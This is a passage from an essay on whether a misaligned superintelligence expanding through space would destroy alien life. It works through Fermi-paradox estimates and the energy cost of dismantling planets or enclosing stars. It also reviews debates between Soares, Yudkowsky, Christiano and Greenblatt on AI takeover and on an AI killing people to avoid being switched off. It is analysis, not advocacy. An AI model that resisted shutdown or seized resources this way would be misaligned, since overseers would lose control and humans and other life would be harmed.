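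Another objection is that small stars may not produce observers at all. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, compared explanations for two facts: humans live early in the age of stars, and they orbit an unusually large one. He found that luck explains these facts about 1,600 times worse than the alternatives, and his most cautious estimate rules out observers around stars below about a third of the Sun's mass. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) draws the weaker conclusion from our star that red dwarfs, the smallest stars, could host about as much life in total as Sun-like ones, but not a large majority of it.

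Excluding small stars makes it less surprising how early humans appeared. But Hanson and colleagues calculate that even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would still put humans among roughly the first tenth of civilizations. To remove the puzzle completely, a critic probably has to assume fewer hard steps as well.

The reasoning from our date can also count against the model. If loud civilizations fill the universe, most observers who ever live may live inside them, long after today. A randomly chosen observer would then almost never belong to a young civilization that sees no others, so our position would be evidence that loud civilizations never take over. Hanson and colleagues avoid this result by comparing humanity only with other civilizations at the stage where they might become loud. Comparing humanity with all observers gives the opposite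 answer, and no observation can settle which comparison is right.

### The chance that nobody is there

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) concludes that we may well be alone in the observable universe. It starts with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. For each factor, the paper uses the whole range of values that current science allows instead of the usual single best guess.

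"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how single best guesses can understate the chance of an empty galaxy. Suppose the fraction of stars with a civilization is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If each factor is set to its best guess of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilization, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has about 100, and the chance that it has none is almost zero. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make civilizations extremely rare.

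In Sandberg and colleagues' full calculation, the main uncertainty is how easily life begins, and their range for this covers about 200 orders of magnitude. The mean result is 27 million civilizations per galaxy, but the median is 0.32. They estimate a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe before considering the lack of evidence of aliens, and 39% to 85% afterwards. The low end is based only on failed searches for signals from nearby stars, while the high end is also based on the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy.

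"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38% using its own ranges for the factors, and at 10% using published guesses. These percentages describe our uncertainty, not how common life actually is. The paper's conclusion still conflicts with the grabby aliens model, which puts many loud (visibly expanding) civilizations in the observable universe. The conflict is mostly over whether humanity's early appearance is evidence about aliens. Without that evidence, it remains quite likely that we are alone.

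An expansion could harm alien life even if we are the only civilization. If there are no others because life hardly ever begins, there may be nobody to harm. But if the rare step is a later one, such as the move from simple cells to complex ones, the AI could reach billions of worlds with life without finding any that could send a signal.

### A worked count

A sphere with a radius of 250 million light-years is close in size to the smaller territories in the grabby aliens model. At 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a cube about 3.26 billion light-years on each side), it contains about 130,000 galaxies. Hanson and colleagues assume an average of 100 million stars per galaxy, which gives about 13 trillion stars. The frequencies in the table are invented, and the counts are calculated from them.

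| What lives there | If life is common | If life is uncommon | If life is extremely rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes, at least | 1 star in 1,000: 13 billion worlds | 1 in 10 million: 1.3 million | 1 in $10^{15}$: 0.013 |
| Animals | 1 in 1 million: 13 million | 1 in 100 billion: 130 | 1 in $10^{18}$: 0.000013 |
| A civilization that has not expanded | 1 in 100 billion: 130 | 1 in $10^{15}$: 0.013 | 1 in $10^{21}$: almost zero |

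A count below one is roughly the chance that the sphere contains any such world. The ocean world from the first section belongs in the second row, where the count ranges from 13 million to almost certainly none.

The density of galaxies matters much less. With Kipping's rounder figure, the sphere would contain about 19,000 galaxies, a seventh as many. The radius can matter more. At 1.5 billion light-years, every count would be about 200 times larger. With no rivals, the probes that Armstrong and Sandberg imagined launching at 80% of light speed could cover about 28,000 times the sphere's volume. Even in the extremely rare case, that volume would include several hundred worlds with microbes.

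The 130 civilizations in the first column would also affect the radius, since they might expand too. A probe at half the speed of light needs about 500 million years to reach the edge of the sphere. If each civilization lasts a million years and is then replaced by a new one, about 65,000 would exist there at some point during the journey. The AI could expect to take the whole sphere unopposed only if each had much less than a 1-in-65,000 chance of expanding.

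### Who is most exposed

Civilizations that are already expanding are the least exposed, because they can hold territory or at least negotiate a border. Other inhabited worlds lack this protection, and few of them will probably have civilizations when the probes arrive. Life on Earth existed for roughly four billion years before human civilization. If humanity then spends a million years as a civilization before expanding, that stage will be only about 1/4,000 as long.

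The life that the probes could harm would also change during their journey of five hundred million years, which is roughly the time since animals became widespread on Earth. A civilization now living near the edge of the sphere would probably have died out or expanded before the probes arrived, while a world that has only microbes today might have animals by then. Fear of retaliation or hope of a good bargain might restrain an AI when it meets another expander, but neither would protect most of the life in its path, because microbes and animals could not threaten the AI or offer it anything in a negotiation.

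## What an indifferent AI would do to inhabited worlds

An AI that gives life no weight would treat an inhabited ocean world like any other planet, as a source of material. Taking enough matter from the planet, or enough energy from its star, would make it uninhabitable. How soon that happens depends on what the AI builds first and how much matter and energy it collects.

### Taking planets apart

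The first factory would probably stand on an asteroid, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider the most generally available landing place. Asteroids are easy to mine because their gravity is weak, so animals on an inhabited planet nearby might notice nothing for a while. But asteroids offer much less material than planets do. All the asteroids in our belt together have less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

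An AI that wanted only starlight might find enough material in the asteroids. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan allows about 4 kilograms of mirror per square metre, but they think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. Enough of this film for a whole Dyson swarm would weigh about a seventh as much as our asteroid belt. An AI that wanted as many computers as possible would have a use for the planets too, and its goals would give it no reason to spare the inhabited ones.

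The energy needed to pull a planet apart against its own gravity is roughly

$$E = \frac{3GM^2}{5R}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the planet's mass and $R$ its radius. For Mercury this comes to $1.8 \times 10^{30}$ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. A planet like Earth would take about a week of the Sun's entire output, or about seven months if the AI wasted as much energy as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. In practice it would take longer, since the machines would have to move all that rock and the hot core would have to cool.

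The animals would die early in the planet's dismantling. Even if the AI spread the work over a thousand years, it would need about 60,000 times the power that Earth absorbs from the Sun. If 1% of that turned into heat at the surface, the oceans would boil.

### Taking the star's light

An AI could also kill the animals without touching their planet, by surrounding its star with a Dyson swarm. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares writes that doing this to the Sun would freeze the biosphere, but that depends on where the AI sends its waste heat. Computers turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, which the swarm would have to radiate away. If it radiated evenly in all directions, a planet outside the swarm would receive about as much power as before, but as infrared. The planet might stay fairly warm, but it would be dark, and photosynthesis of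 the kind plants use on Earth would stop. Microbes that live on chemical energy from the sea floor could last much longer than the animals.

A swarm outside the planet's orbit would cause the opposite problem by trapping heat around the planet. Peters (2025) modelled this for Earth in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. A complete sphere large enough for its solar cells to work well would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. As a compromise, Peters describes a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would warm Earth by less than 3°C but generate only 4% of the Sun's power.

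An AI could also mine the star itself, for instance to save its hydrogen for more efficient reactors. By the usual rule of thumb, a Sun-like star that lost a tenth of its mass would dim by about a third. Its weaker gravity would let the planets drift outward by about 11%. Together these changes would roughly halve the light reaching the ocean world.

An indifferent AI would endanger the animals on an inhabited world mainly through what it does to their planet and star, since their bodies would add almost nothing to its supplies. Soares argues that such an AI would still burn the biosphere if that yielded more energy than collecting it took, because the AI could use both the biosphere and the Sun. His logic is right, but all the living matter on Earth would release only as much energy as the Sun gives off in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

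An AI that collects a star's light could leave an inhabited planet its share and lose very little energy. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, notes that Earth intercepts only $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the Sun's light, so an AI that let just that light through would lose less than a billionth of the energy it could otherwise collect.

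A real gap would need to be larger, because the Sun is a wide disc. With collectors at Mercury's distance, a gap that showed Earth the whole Sun would take up about one part in 70,000 of the swarm. Since Earth moves, a simpler design would leave a permanent ring open. The swarm would then lose about 0.7% of the light, though a second layer of collectors farther out could catch most of what missed Earth. Even so, if the swarm radiated its waste heat evenly, Earth would receive its normal sunlight and about as much again in infrared, which would warm it by roughly 50°C. An AI could design around this, but only if it had a reason to keep the planet alive.

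### Killing life and preventing it

Most stars the AI reached would probably have no life around them. In the earlier table's most generous case, one star in a million has animals and one in a thousand has at least microbes. If the AI used every star, it would kill the inhabitants of those worlds and end any chance of life arising around the rest.

The moral disagreement described at the start is about whether this second loss wrongs anyone. The loss also calls for a different kind of protection, because an AI that spared every creature it found could still take a lifeless young planet with warm oceans, or mine a star that would have shone for another five billion years. An indifferent AI would do both kinds of harm to a world with only microbes, by killing the microbes and preventing whatever they might have become.

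### Why aliens would lose along with humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, and Soares discuss this harm in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who suspect them of caring only about humans. They say they hold *cosmopolitan values*, meaning they care about the wellbeing and aims of minds very unlike their own, and that they would welcome a future full of strange alien civilizations. They oppose building superintelligence soon partly because they think it would destroy that future.

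They argue that most possible minds do not hold cosmopolitan values. If people give power to a mind without them, it will probably want so many resources that no other civilization can exist in its part of the universe. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a society that tolerates everyone may let the intolerant destroy it. In their "cosmic" version, people who want a diverse universe must not give control to a mind that would make everything the same.

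Soares illustrates this with a parable. A new superintelligence burns humanity and the biosphere for fuel, leaves at nearly the speed of light, and tears apart the stars of young alien civilizations. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures speak lines that never repeat. Nobody watches the shows, and the AI feels nothing. Soares is replying to people who hope that an AI with complicated goals would create something worthwhile, since the shows are very complicated but still worthless.

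An AI that wants all the matter it can get and cares about nobody else would clearly harm aliens as well as humans. It is less clear that companies would build such an AI, since training does not pick a mind at random from all possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that present methods can't reliably produce the right values, but no experiment has tested that claim on a superintelligence.

### Would slight kindness be enough?

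Even a very weak concern for a planet's inhabitants might lead an AI to spare them, because it would give up so few resources by doing so. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, made this argument in a reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and on treating fictional characters well.

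Christiano thought that an AI probably would show some kindness to weaker creatures. In a later exchange with Soares, he pointed out that humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and that they would give more than a millionth of their resources to weak creatures. Human preferences are a messy mixture, and an AI's probably would be too, so there are many ways they could come to include some kindness. Training also makes AI imitate people and rewards it for appearing kind. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mainly because AIs might fight one another or kill people in order to win.

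Soares answered that an AI could care about weak creatures in many ways, most of them bad for the creatures. It might grant their every wish and let them ruin themselves. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would try to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than grant its wishes or leave it alone. Human kindness includes an urge to improve others, and an AI's kindness might include stranger urges. Christiano replied that most people would ask the creatures what they wanted and stop if the creatures hated the help. The exchange moved Soares slightly toward the view that an AI might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them, though he remained undecided.

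Yudkowsky and Soares develop the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise edit the humans. An AI that counted all animals nearly equally might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

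These examples show that slight kindness does not guarantee a good life, but they are weaker evidence that the creatures would die. Leaving a planet alone is much easier than working out what its inhabitants would want if they were wiser, and being left alone may be all that matters for the ocean animals.

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay assumes a completely indifferent AI. It compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Arnault won't send to a stranger just because he is rich. Yudkowsky makes clear that the outcome depends on whether the AI wants to help. His analogy therefore refutes the claim that an indifferent AI would spare Earth because space is big, but it doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent.

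The disagreement also depends on the form that slight caring takes. An AI could set aside a fixed share of its resources, $s$, for weak creatures. If $s$ were a billionth and the AI controlled the 4.1 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach, the creatures would get about four galaxies. Alternatively, the AI could judge each world separately and spare it only if

$$v > c$$

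where $v$ is the value it places on the living world and $c$ is the value of whatever else it could make with the same resources. A small $v$ then loses every time. Someone who slightly likes apples but much prefers peaches may never buy an apple, however rich they get.

Ryan Greenblatt expects something closer to the fixed share because people already act that way. He argues that even fairly strict utilitarians would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that an AI that took over would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive in 85% of cases, either because it cares about them or because others would give it something in return. He puts the chance that the motive exists and is strong enough at about 70%. A commenter who accepted the basic reasoning put the chance that the AI would care even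 a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI would care enough about humans for their own sake at about 35%. These guesses differ so much that nobody should rely on slight kindness, but near-certainty that an AI would have none is also hard to justify.

### Aliens compared with humans

Aliens are less likely than humans to benefit from an AI's training. Human writing is full of people's wishes and their objections to being killed, and developers reward AIs for pleasing people, so an AI could easily learn a preference about humans in particular. It would never have met an alien, and the aliens in its training data would mostly be fictional. Christiano suggested that an AI might care about the civilization that made it and dealt with it, but that reason wouldn't extend to the ocean animals.

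His broader version could extend to some aliens. It concerns respect for the preferences of weak beings that already exist, which would include a civilization on another planet. It might also include animals, if the AI recognised that they had preferences. But it would not cover microbes, which have no preferences, or life that has not yet arisen.

Aliens would be safer than humans in some ways. Much of the danger to humans comes from the takeover itself, when an AI might kill people to stop them from switching it off. By the time it reached another star, it would have little to fear from the inhabitants. It would also be less likely to have developed a strange interest in them during training that made it want to remake them. A civilization that could build its own superintelligence would be in more danger. Soares gives the risk of such a rival as a reason for an AI to destroy humanity,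 but according to another reply to his essay, even several superintelligent guards per person would take up a negligible share of the AI's resources.

Sparing many worlds takes more resources than sparing one, but the AI would also have more resources, so what matters is the share it gives up. The table uses the generous frequencies given earlier and also assumes that one star in ten has a planet where life could arise. The first two rows show the least the AI could give up to let light through to Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars.

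| What the AI leaves alone | Share of all starlight it gives up |
|---|---|
| Light falling on planets with animals | about $5 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Light falling on planets with at least microbes | about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Every star with animals | one millionth |
| Every star with at least microbes | one thousandth |
| Every star with a planet where life could arise | one tenth |

An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources would have more than enough for the first two rows. It could completely spare only one in a thousand of the stars that have animals, and it would fall far short of what the last row requires. A slightly kind AI might therefore save existing creatures across whole galaxies while almost all future life was still lost.

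Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive, perhaps only in a shelter, would set an AI back mainly through delay, because it would have to build its first industry slightly more slowly. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. By the earlier estimate for waiting a million years, a one-year delay would lose about one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Preserving Earth itself would require a larger sacrifice, but he thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. A probe that left the ocean world alone would delay only its own work, since the AI would have factories around many other stars.

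Greenblatt also lists cases in which slight kindness fails, some of which could get worse at a distance. An impatient AI might refuse even a short delay. AIs racing for territory could lose a lot by slowing down, and such a race could run along the whole frontier. If some probes stopped to protect living worlds, those that did not might reach the next stars first and make more copies. An AI could also easily neglect a very small priority, as people and companies often do.

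The argument from slight kindness is weaker for aliens than for humans because its main support is training on human data, which gives an AI many reasons to care about humans and few to extend that care to others. The resources an AI would give up to spare aliens are a much smaller obstacle, unless the aim is to protect life that has yet to arise.

### Sparing life without caring about it

An AI might keep the ocean world for science. Life that began independently of Earth's could teach it things about biology that it couldn't easily calculate. But it might need only a record of that life, and one gram of the diamond memory that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could hold the genomes of more than a trillion species, even if each genome were as long as a human's. An AI that wanted to watch evolution continue would have a better reason to protect the planet, though perhaps not the thousandth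 planet like it. Scientific interest could also lead an AI to run painful experiments.

Trade offers the inhabitants less hope. Yudkowsky considers the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which a country that is better at making everything still gains by trading with one that is worse. The principle assumes that both countries go on existing, so it doesn't show that the stronger one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay. An alien civilization would have to offer something the AI couldn't make more efficiently from the same matter and sunlight.

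An AI might instead spare inhabited worlds for a reward. Greenblatt thinks an AI might spare humans because aliens it met later would reward it, and it could spare other species for the same reason. But this would keep the inhabitants alive only if the aliens cared about their lives. Collectors might be satisfied with stored genomes or scanned brains, and Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save human brain-states to sell to aliens. Such trade could also be dangerous, since an AI could threaten to hurt its captives if it knew others cared about them.

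Fear of stronger civilizations might work better, because they could punish an AI that destroyed life or broke norms they shared. Suppose that sparing living worlds would use up a billionth of the AI's resources and that punishment would take away a hundredth. Sparing them would be worthwhile for the AI if the chance of punishment were above one in ten million. Christiano adds that an AI might not be able to tell whether its victory was real. Others could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly.

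Both arguments work only if the AI believes that such observers exist and want living worlds spared. Under the grabby aliens model, the AI might not meet another expander for hundreds of millions of years, by which time evidence of what it had destroyed could be hard to find. Some observers might also prefer copies of the inhabitants or an empty planet. Since sparing a world can take so few resources, even these weak reasons could be enough to make the AI do it, but an AI that dismissed them would have no other reason to hold back.

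### Could the AI be a worthy successor?

Some people think that replacing humans with AI could be acceptable or even good. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took over, and called it arrogant to think that humans should last forever. They also cite a New York Times report that Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win.

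In a more careful version that Christiano described, an AI's goals might look pointless to humans only because they are unfamiliar. Human values also came from a selection process that wasn't directed at anything good, and people in the AI's position would not want to be slaves. On this view, a universe shaped by AI could contain a lot of value even if no human would have chosen it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI might have no experiences, and that even a sentient AI would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They say that humanity should build superintelligence someday, but only after understanding the technology much better. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI has experiences, so the successor view requires taking a large risk on minds that may feel nothing.

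Even if the AI had a rich inner life, the successor view would justify less than its supporters might hope. Humans could perhaps give up their own place to something they had made, but they have no right to give up anyone else's, just as a man cannot leave his neighbour's house to his daughter. The ocean animals and any alien civilizations would have had no part in the decision. Few humans would accept the same reasoning from an alien AI that arrived to take the Sun.

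## How harm to other civilizations changes the value of preventing misaligned AI

If humans died out and left nothing behind, other civilizations could still settle the galaxies humans might have settled. A misaligned AI that outlived humans and kept expanding would take those galaxies. Humanity loses its future in both cases, so there is little reason to distinguish them if only human losses count, but people who also care about aliens may think the AI disaster is much worse.

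### Dying out and leaving an AI behind

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok made part of this argument in 2022. He started with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent everything the survivors' descendants might have done. Tabarrok added the view, associated with the philosopher Peter Singer, that a being's interests count whatever its species. In his example, astronomers find city lights on a planet orbiting the nearest star. Civilizations would then probably be common, and if humans died out, another species would settle the galaxy in their place. The two wars would therefore differ little in the long run, and the first 99% of deaths would matter more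 than the last 1%.

Tabarrok concluded that people who care about the distant future could accept bigger gambles if such aliens existed. Human extinction would no longer be uniquely bad, so a technology that might either destroy humanity or make it flourish would look more attractive. He gave AI as one example, but it is a poor one, as some readers of his essay objected, because an AI that killed humanity might later kill the aliens too.

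### Who else would use the galaxies

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025), a series of essays, treats extinction and misaligned expansion as separate outcomes. It examines the hypotheses that other expanding civilizations would eventually take most of the resources humanity would have taken, and that they would create about as much value per unit of resources as humanity's civilization would. If both were completely true, nothing would be lost in the long run by humanity never expanding. Riché thinks they are largely true. He estimates that others would take 84% of the resources and use them 90% as well, recovering about 75% of the value.

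The 84% comes from simulations by Tristan Cook, who also replicated the grabby aliens model. A 2019 analysis by Lukas Finnveden gives a more cautious figure of 64%. In that analysis, humanity could expect to get about 5% of the reachable universe, and other civilizations would take 64% of that share if humanity did not. Both figures are averages over many possible universes, not probabilities that aliens exist, and they depend on how much weight each universe gets.

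That weight depends in turn on *evidential decision theory*, the view that people should choose the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about what exact copies of themselves are choosing far away. A large enough universe would contain such copies, and there should be more of them where civilizations are more common.

Counting the choices of one's copies can greatly change the estimate of how much others would recover, as an example with invented figures shows. Take two equally likely universes. In the lonely one, humanity could get 100 units of resources that nobody else would ever use. In the crowded one, humanity could get only 5 units, and others would take 95% of those if humanity didn't. A person who considers only their own effects gives the universes weights of 100 and 5, so others would recover about 5% of the resources at stake. Now suppose the crowded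 universe has a thousand times as many copies of that person, all making the same choice. The weights become 100 and 5,000, and others would recover about 93%.

Riché accepts that the first hypothesis is mostly wrong for people who ignore their copies. He argues that people who are merely unsure should still be guided mainly by the evidential view, because all their copies together would affect far more than one person could. This argument is hard to accept because it means following whichever theory implies the highest stakes, even if that theory is doubtful.

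The true share could also be higher than 84%, because Earth should stay habitable for another one to two billion years and another species might evolve and expand from here. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned this in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025). He found it plausible that evolution rarely produces a technological culture like ours, and that nothing would therefore replace humans if a pandemic killed them all.

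Delay would lower the share, since stars burn fuel while nobody is using them. But if aliens arrived 500 million years after humans would have, a Sun-like star would burn only about 5% of its lifetime fuel in the meantime.

### Would others use them as well?

There is less evidence for the 90% figure, which Riché calls speculative. His best guess is between 95% and 99%, but he uses 90% to be cautious. His 80% confidence range runs from a quarter of the value humanity would create to twice that value. He starts from a principle of mediocrity, under which we should expect other civilizations to do about as well as us if nothing we know sets humanity apart from them. Since predictions about the far future are so uncertain, he thinks only strong evidence that humans are unusual should change that expectation much.

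*The Convergent Path to the Stars*, another part of the series, argues that competition narrows the range of beings who shape an expansion. Some kinds of chemistry and some planets produce intelligent life sooner than others. One species comes to dominate its planet, and then the regions, countries and companies that grow fastest gain power over the rest. On Earth, most of the influence might end up with the ten most powerful people in AI, or with the top ten thousand if power is more spread out. Their counterparts elsewhere might resemble them because they came through similar contests.

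The essay argues only for similarity, and its argument explains these beings' abilities better than their values. A species that builds starships must be good at engineering and able to cooperate, but it doesn't have to care about the animals on another planet. Even people in a single country, who have come through all the same contests, disagree about how to treat animals. Even if the 90% is right, it is an average made under uncertainty, so it is consistent with a universe in which some civilizations create paradises and others fill their planets with misery.

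### Putting the pieces together

Riché combines the estimates in a simple model. An aligned expansion from Earth has a value of 1 and a misaligned one has a value of 0. If nothing expands from Earth, others use the region and create a value of $C$. The expected value is

$$U = S \cdot P(A|S) + (1-S) \cdot C, \qquad C = P(A|S) \cdot \text{ENH}$$

where $S$ is the chance that Earth's civilization expands, $P(A|S)$ is the chance that it is aligned if it does, and ENH, named after the existence neutrality hypothesis, is the share of value that others would recover. $P(A|S)$ appears in $C$ because the model assumes that aliens succeed at alignment as often as we do. But $C$ stays fixed when our own chances change, since our efforts on Earth don't help aliens with theirs.

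Suppose there is a 50% chance of alignment, every aligned AI expands, and half of misaligned AIs do. Then $S = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, and $P(A|S) = 0.5/0.75 = 2/3$. With ENH at 0.75, $C$ is 0.5. The table shows how much value each change adds per unit of probability, so changing a probability by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the figure shown.

| Change | If others recover nothing (ENH = 0) | If others recover 75% (ENH = 0.75) |
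|---|---|---|
| Make expansion from Earth more likely, with the same odds of alignment | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Stop a misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 0.50 |
| Make an expanding AI aligned instead of misaligned | 1 | 1 |

These figures leave out Riché's adjustment for tractability, which assumes that probabilities near 0 or 1 are harder to change.

Preventing a nuclear war that would kill everyone belongs in the first row. If other civilizations would recover 75% of the long-term value lost in such a war, preventing it has only a quarter as much long-term value, though it would still save more than eight billion lives. The value in the second row rises instead. In an otherwise empty universe, the model assigns the same value whether a misaligned AI breaks down on Earth or takes a billion galaxies. If there are other civilizations, a breakdown on Earth preserves half the value of the best outcome,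 so developers would have a reason to build AIs that would stay home if they turned out misaligned.

The value of alignment is the same in both columns. By this count, aliens make what happens if alignment fails more important, but they don't make it more important to align an AI that is going to expand.

### Is a misaligned future worth nothing?

A misaligned AI might create some value, or do active harm. Let $m$ be the value of a misaligned expansion, and suppose that misaligned AIs built by aliens have the same value. In the example, $C$ becomes $0.5 + 0.25m$, so stopping a misaligned AI from expanding is worth

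$$C - m = 0.5 - 0.75m.$$

If $m$ is 0.1, this comes to about 0.43. If the AI's future is bad enough that $m$ is −0.2, it comes to 0.65. Stopping the AI would do harm only if $m$ were above two-thirds, meaning a misaligned future was nearly as good as an aligned one.

Much depends on whether such AIs would be conscious. In a 2022 essay, Soares was about 90% confident that if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. In Tremlett's debate, the Oxford moral philosopher Will MacAskill put the chance that an AI takeover would lead to many conscious AIs at 80% or more. Even if he is right, $m$ could be positive or negative, because conscious AIs could suffer.

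The model also leaves out the aliens that the AI would kill. It counts what happens to the resources, so it treats a galaxy with inhabitants much like an empty one. This omission hardly matters to someone who simply adds up all the good lives there could ever be. The most generous case in the earlier worked count had 130 civilizations among 13 trillion stars. If every star could support a civilization, those 130 would be about a hundred-billionth of what was at stake.

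Many people would reject that way of counting, because killing someone seems much worse than failing to create someone new. In the debate, the independent researcher Michael St Jules said he doesn't think creating happy beings for their own sake makes things better, but he wants things to go well for beings who will exist. MacAskill replied that almost anything we do changes which people will be born, so we can hardly benefit particular future humans. He pointed out that aliens are different, because our actions today don't affect who they are.

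Physics supports St Jules's point, because nothing humans do can change which animals live on the ocean world until a probe or a signal arrives from Earth. The animals alive when the probe lands would have existed anyway, and the AI would make their lives worse. On a view like his, harming them is a simpler wrong than failing to create human descendants, and the model gives it no weight.

MacAskill also doubted that value keeps growing in proportion to resources, which the model assumes. He imagined a flourishing society that stays in the solar system and lasts five billion years. There are about $10^{22}$ stars within reach, so if value were proportional to resources, that society would achieve less than one part in $10^{22}$ of the possible value. He found this very hard to believe, though he thought the alternatives had serious problems too. If one good civilization can achieve much of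 the possible value, it matters less who gets the empty galaxies. A misaligned AI would then do most of its harm by destroying inhabited worlds or by leaving a young civilization no room to live.

### Are humans better or worse than average?

If we assume that aliens succeed at alignment as often as humans do, then the worse humans are at alignment, the less there is to protect from a misaligned AI. Suppose humanity's chance of alignment is only 1%, and half of misaligned AIs still expand. Then $P(A|S)$ is about 0.02 and $C$ about 0.015, so stopping a misaligned AI from expanding is worth very little. That result makes sense if alignment is so hard that nearly every civilization fails at it, but not if humans are unusually careless.

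Soares's guesses fit the second explanation better. He was pessimistic about humanity in the 2022 essay, but he guessed that only about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Some would be smarter or better coordinated than humans, and a species with a hive mind, for example, would have less need to rush. If the other two-thirds succeed and use resources as well as aligned humans would, and aliens take 84% of our region, then $C$ is $0.84 \times 2/3 = 0.56$. With humanity's chance of alignment still at 1%, making expansion from Earth more likely is worth $0.02 - 0.56 = -0.54$. A person who believed this should prefer that nothing ever left Earth, unless humans became much better at alignment. Riché allows for this case by noting that ENH could be above 100% for people who think humanity is especially bad at alignment.

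Soares thought a region run by aliens, even those with well-aligned AI, would probably be a lot better than an empty one, but orders of magnitude worse than one run by humans who never became much smarter than they are now. One reason is that aliens might not be conscious. He put the chance that many advanced species are conscious at only one in three or four. He also thought there was about a one-in-four chance that he had made a huge mistake in his reasoning.

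He also imagined that humans never build superintelligence. He gave them a 20% chance of keeping control of their region, a 50% chance of losing it to evolved aliens and a 30% chance of losing it to a misaligned AI that aliens had built. From his rounded odds, the result has about a 39% chance of being "pretty good" or better, a 58% chance of being "meh" and a 3% chance of being bad. He called all these numbers rough and unstable.

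If aligned aliens created a tenth as much value as aligned humans, which is generous by Soares's standards, $C$ would fall from 0.56 to 0.056. Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding would then be worth about a ninth as much as in the table. This result depends on the standard of value used. Soares judges alien futures by cosmopolitan values, which include concern for aliens but which he regards as human values that other species may lack. In a reply to a reader, Riché suggested a different kind of impartiality, in which someone who values a thing only because humans value it should also value things because aliens value them. By that standard, an alien future would lose much less value for being strange to us.

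Several participants in Tremlett's debate questioned whether humans should treat themselves as a typical civilization. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, said he had some control over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do. He found it implausible that the human and alien futures would have similar value, since the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that his hypothesis compares the value we should expect from each civilization and isn't about how much control anyone has. John said he had understood that. He meant that the human future could go many ways and that he could help steer it.

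John's control over the human future is a good reason to work on improving it, and that work already has a high value in the model. His control doesn't show that the human future will be better than average unless we can expect people like him to succeed more often than their alien counterparts, who presumably have some control over their own worlds. John also asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be similar to letting another civilization take over. Riché said it would be far worse, because alien civilizations also have a chance of aligning their AI with good values, while a misaligned AI is one whose alignment has already failed.

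MacAskill had some sympathy with the mediocrity principle but raised a more precise problem. Suppose the human future has value V, and a joint effort could raise it to V+ or lower it to V−. Saying that alien futures are worth V, rather than V+ or V−, seems arbitrary. He thought we should instead compare our prospects with those of a civilization picked at random, and we might reasonably conclude that ours are quite a bit better or worse.

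Riché answered that this would not matter much if the three values differed by less than about 1%, and that larger differences would arise only if people became much more certain about the effects of their actions. That may be true of one person's efforts, but MacAskill was asking what everyone could do together, and the model allows for large changes. If a joint effort raised the chance that an expansion from Earth would be aligned from two-thirds to 80%, the expected value of that expansion would rise by a fifth. With alien prospects unchanged, the share of that value that others could recover would fall from 75% to about 63%, making humanity harder to replace. Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding would still be worth 0.5, because the aliens would have just as much to lose.

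## Recognizing moral patients in unfamiliar life and minds

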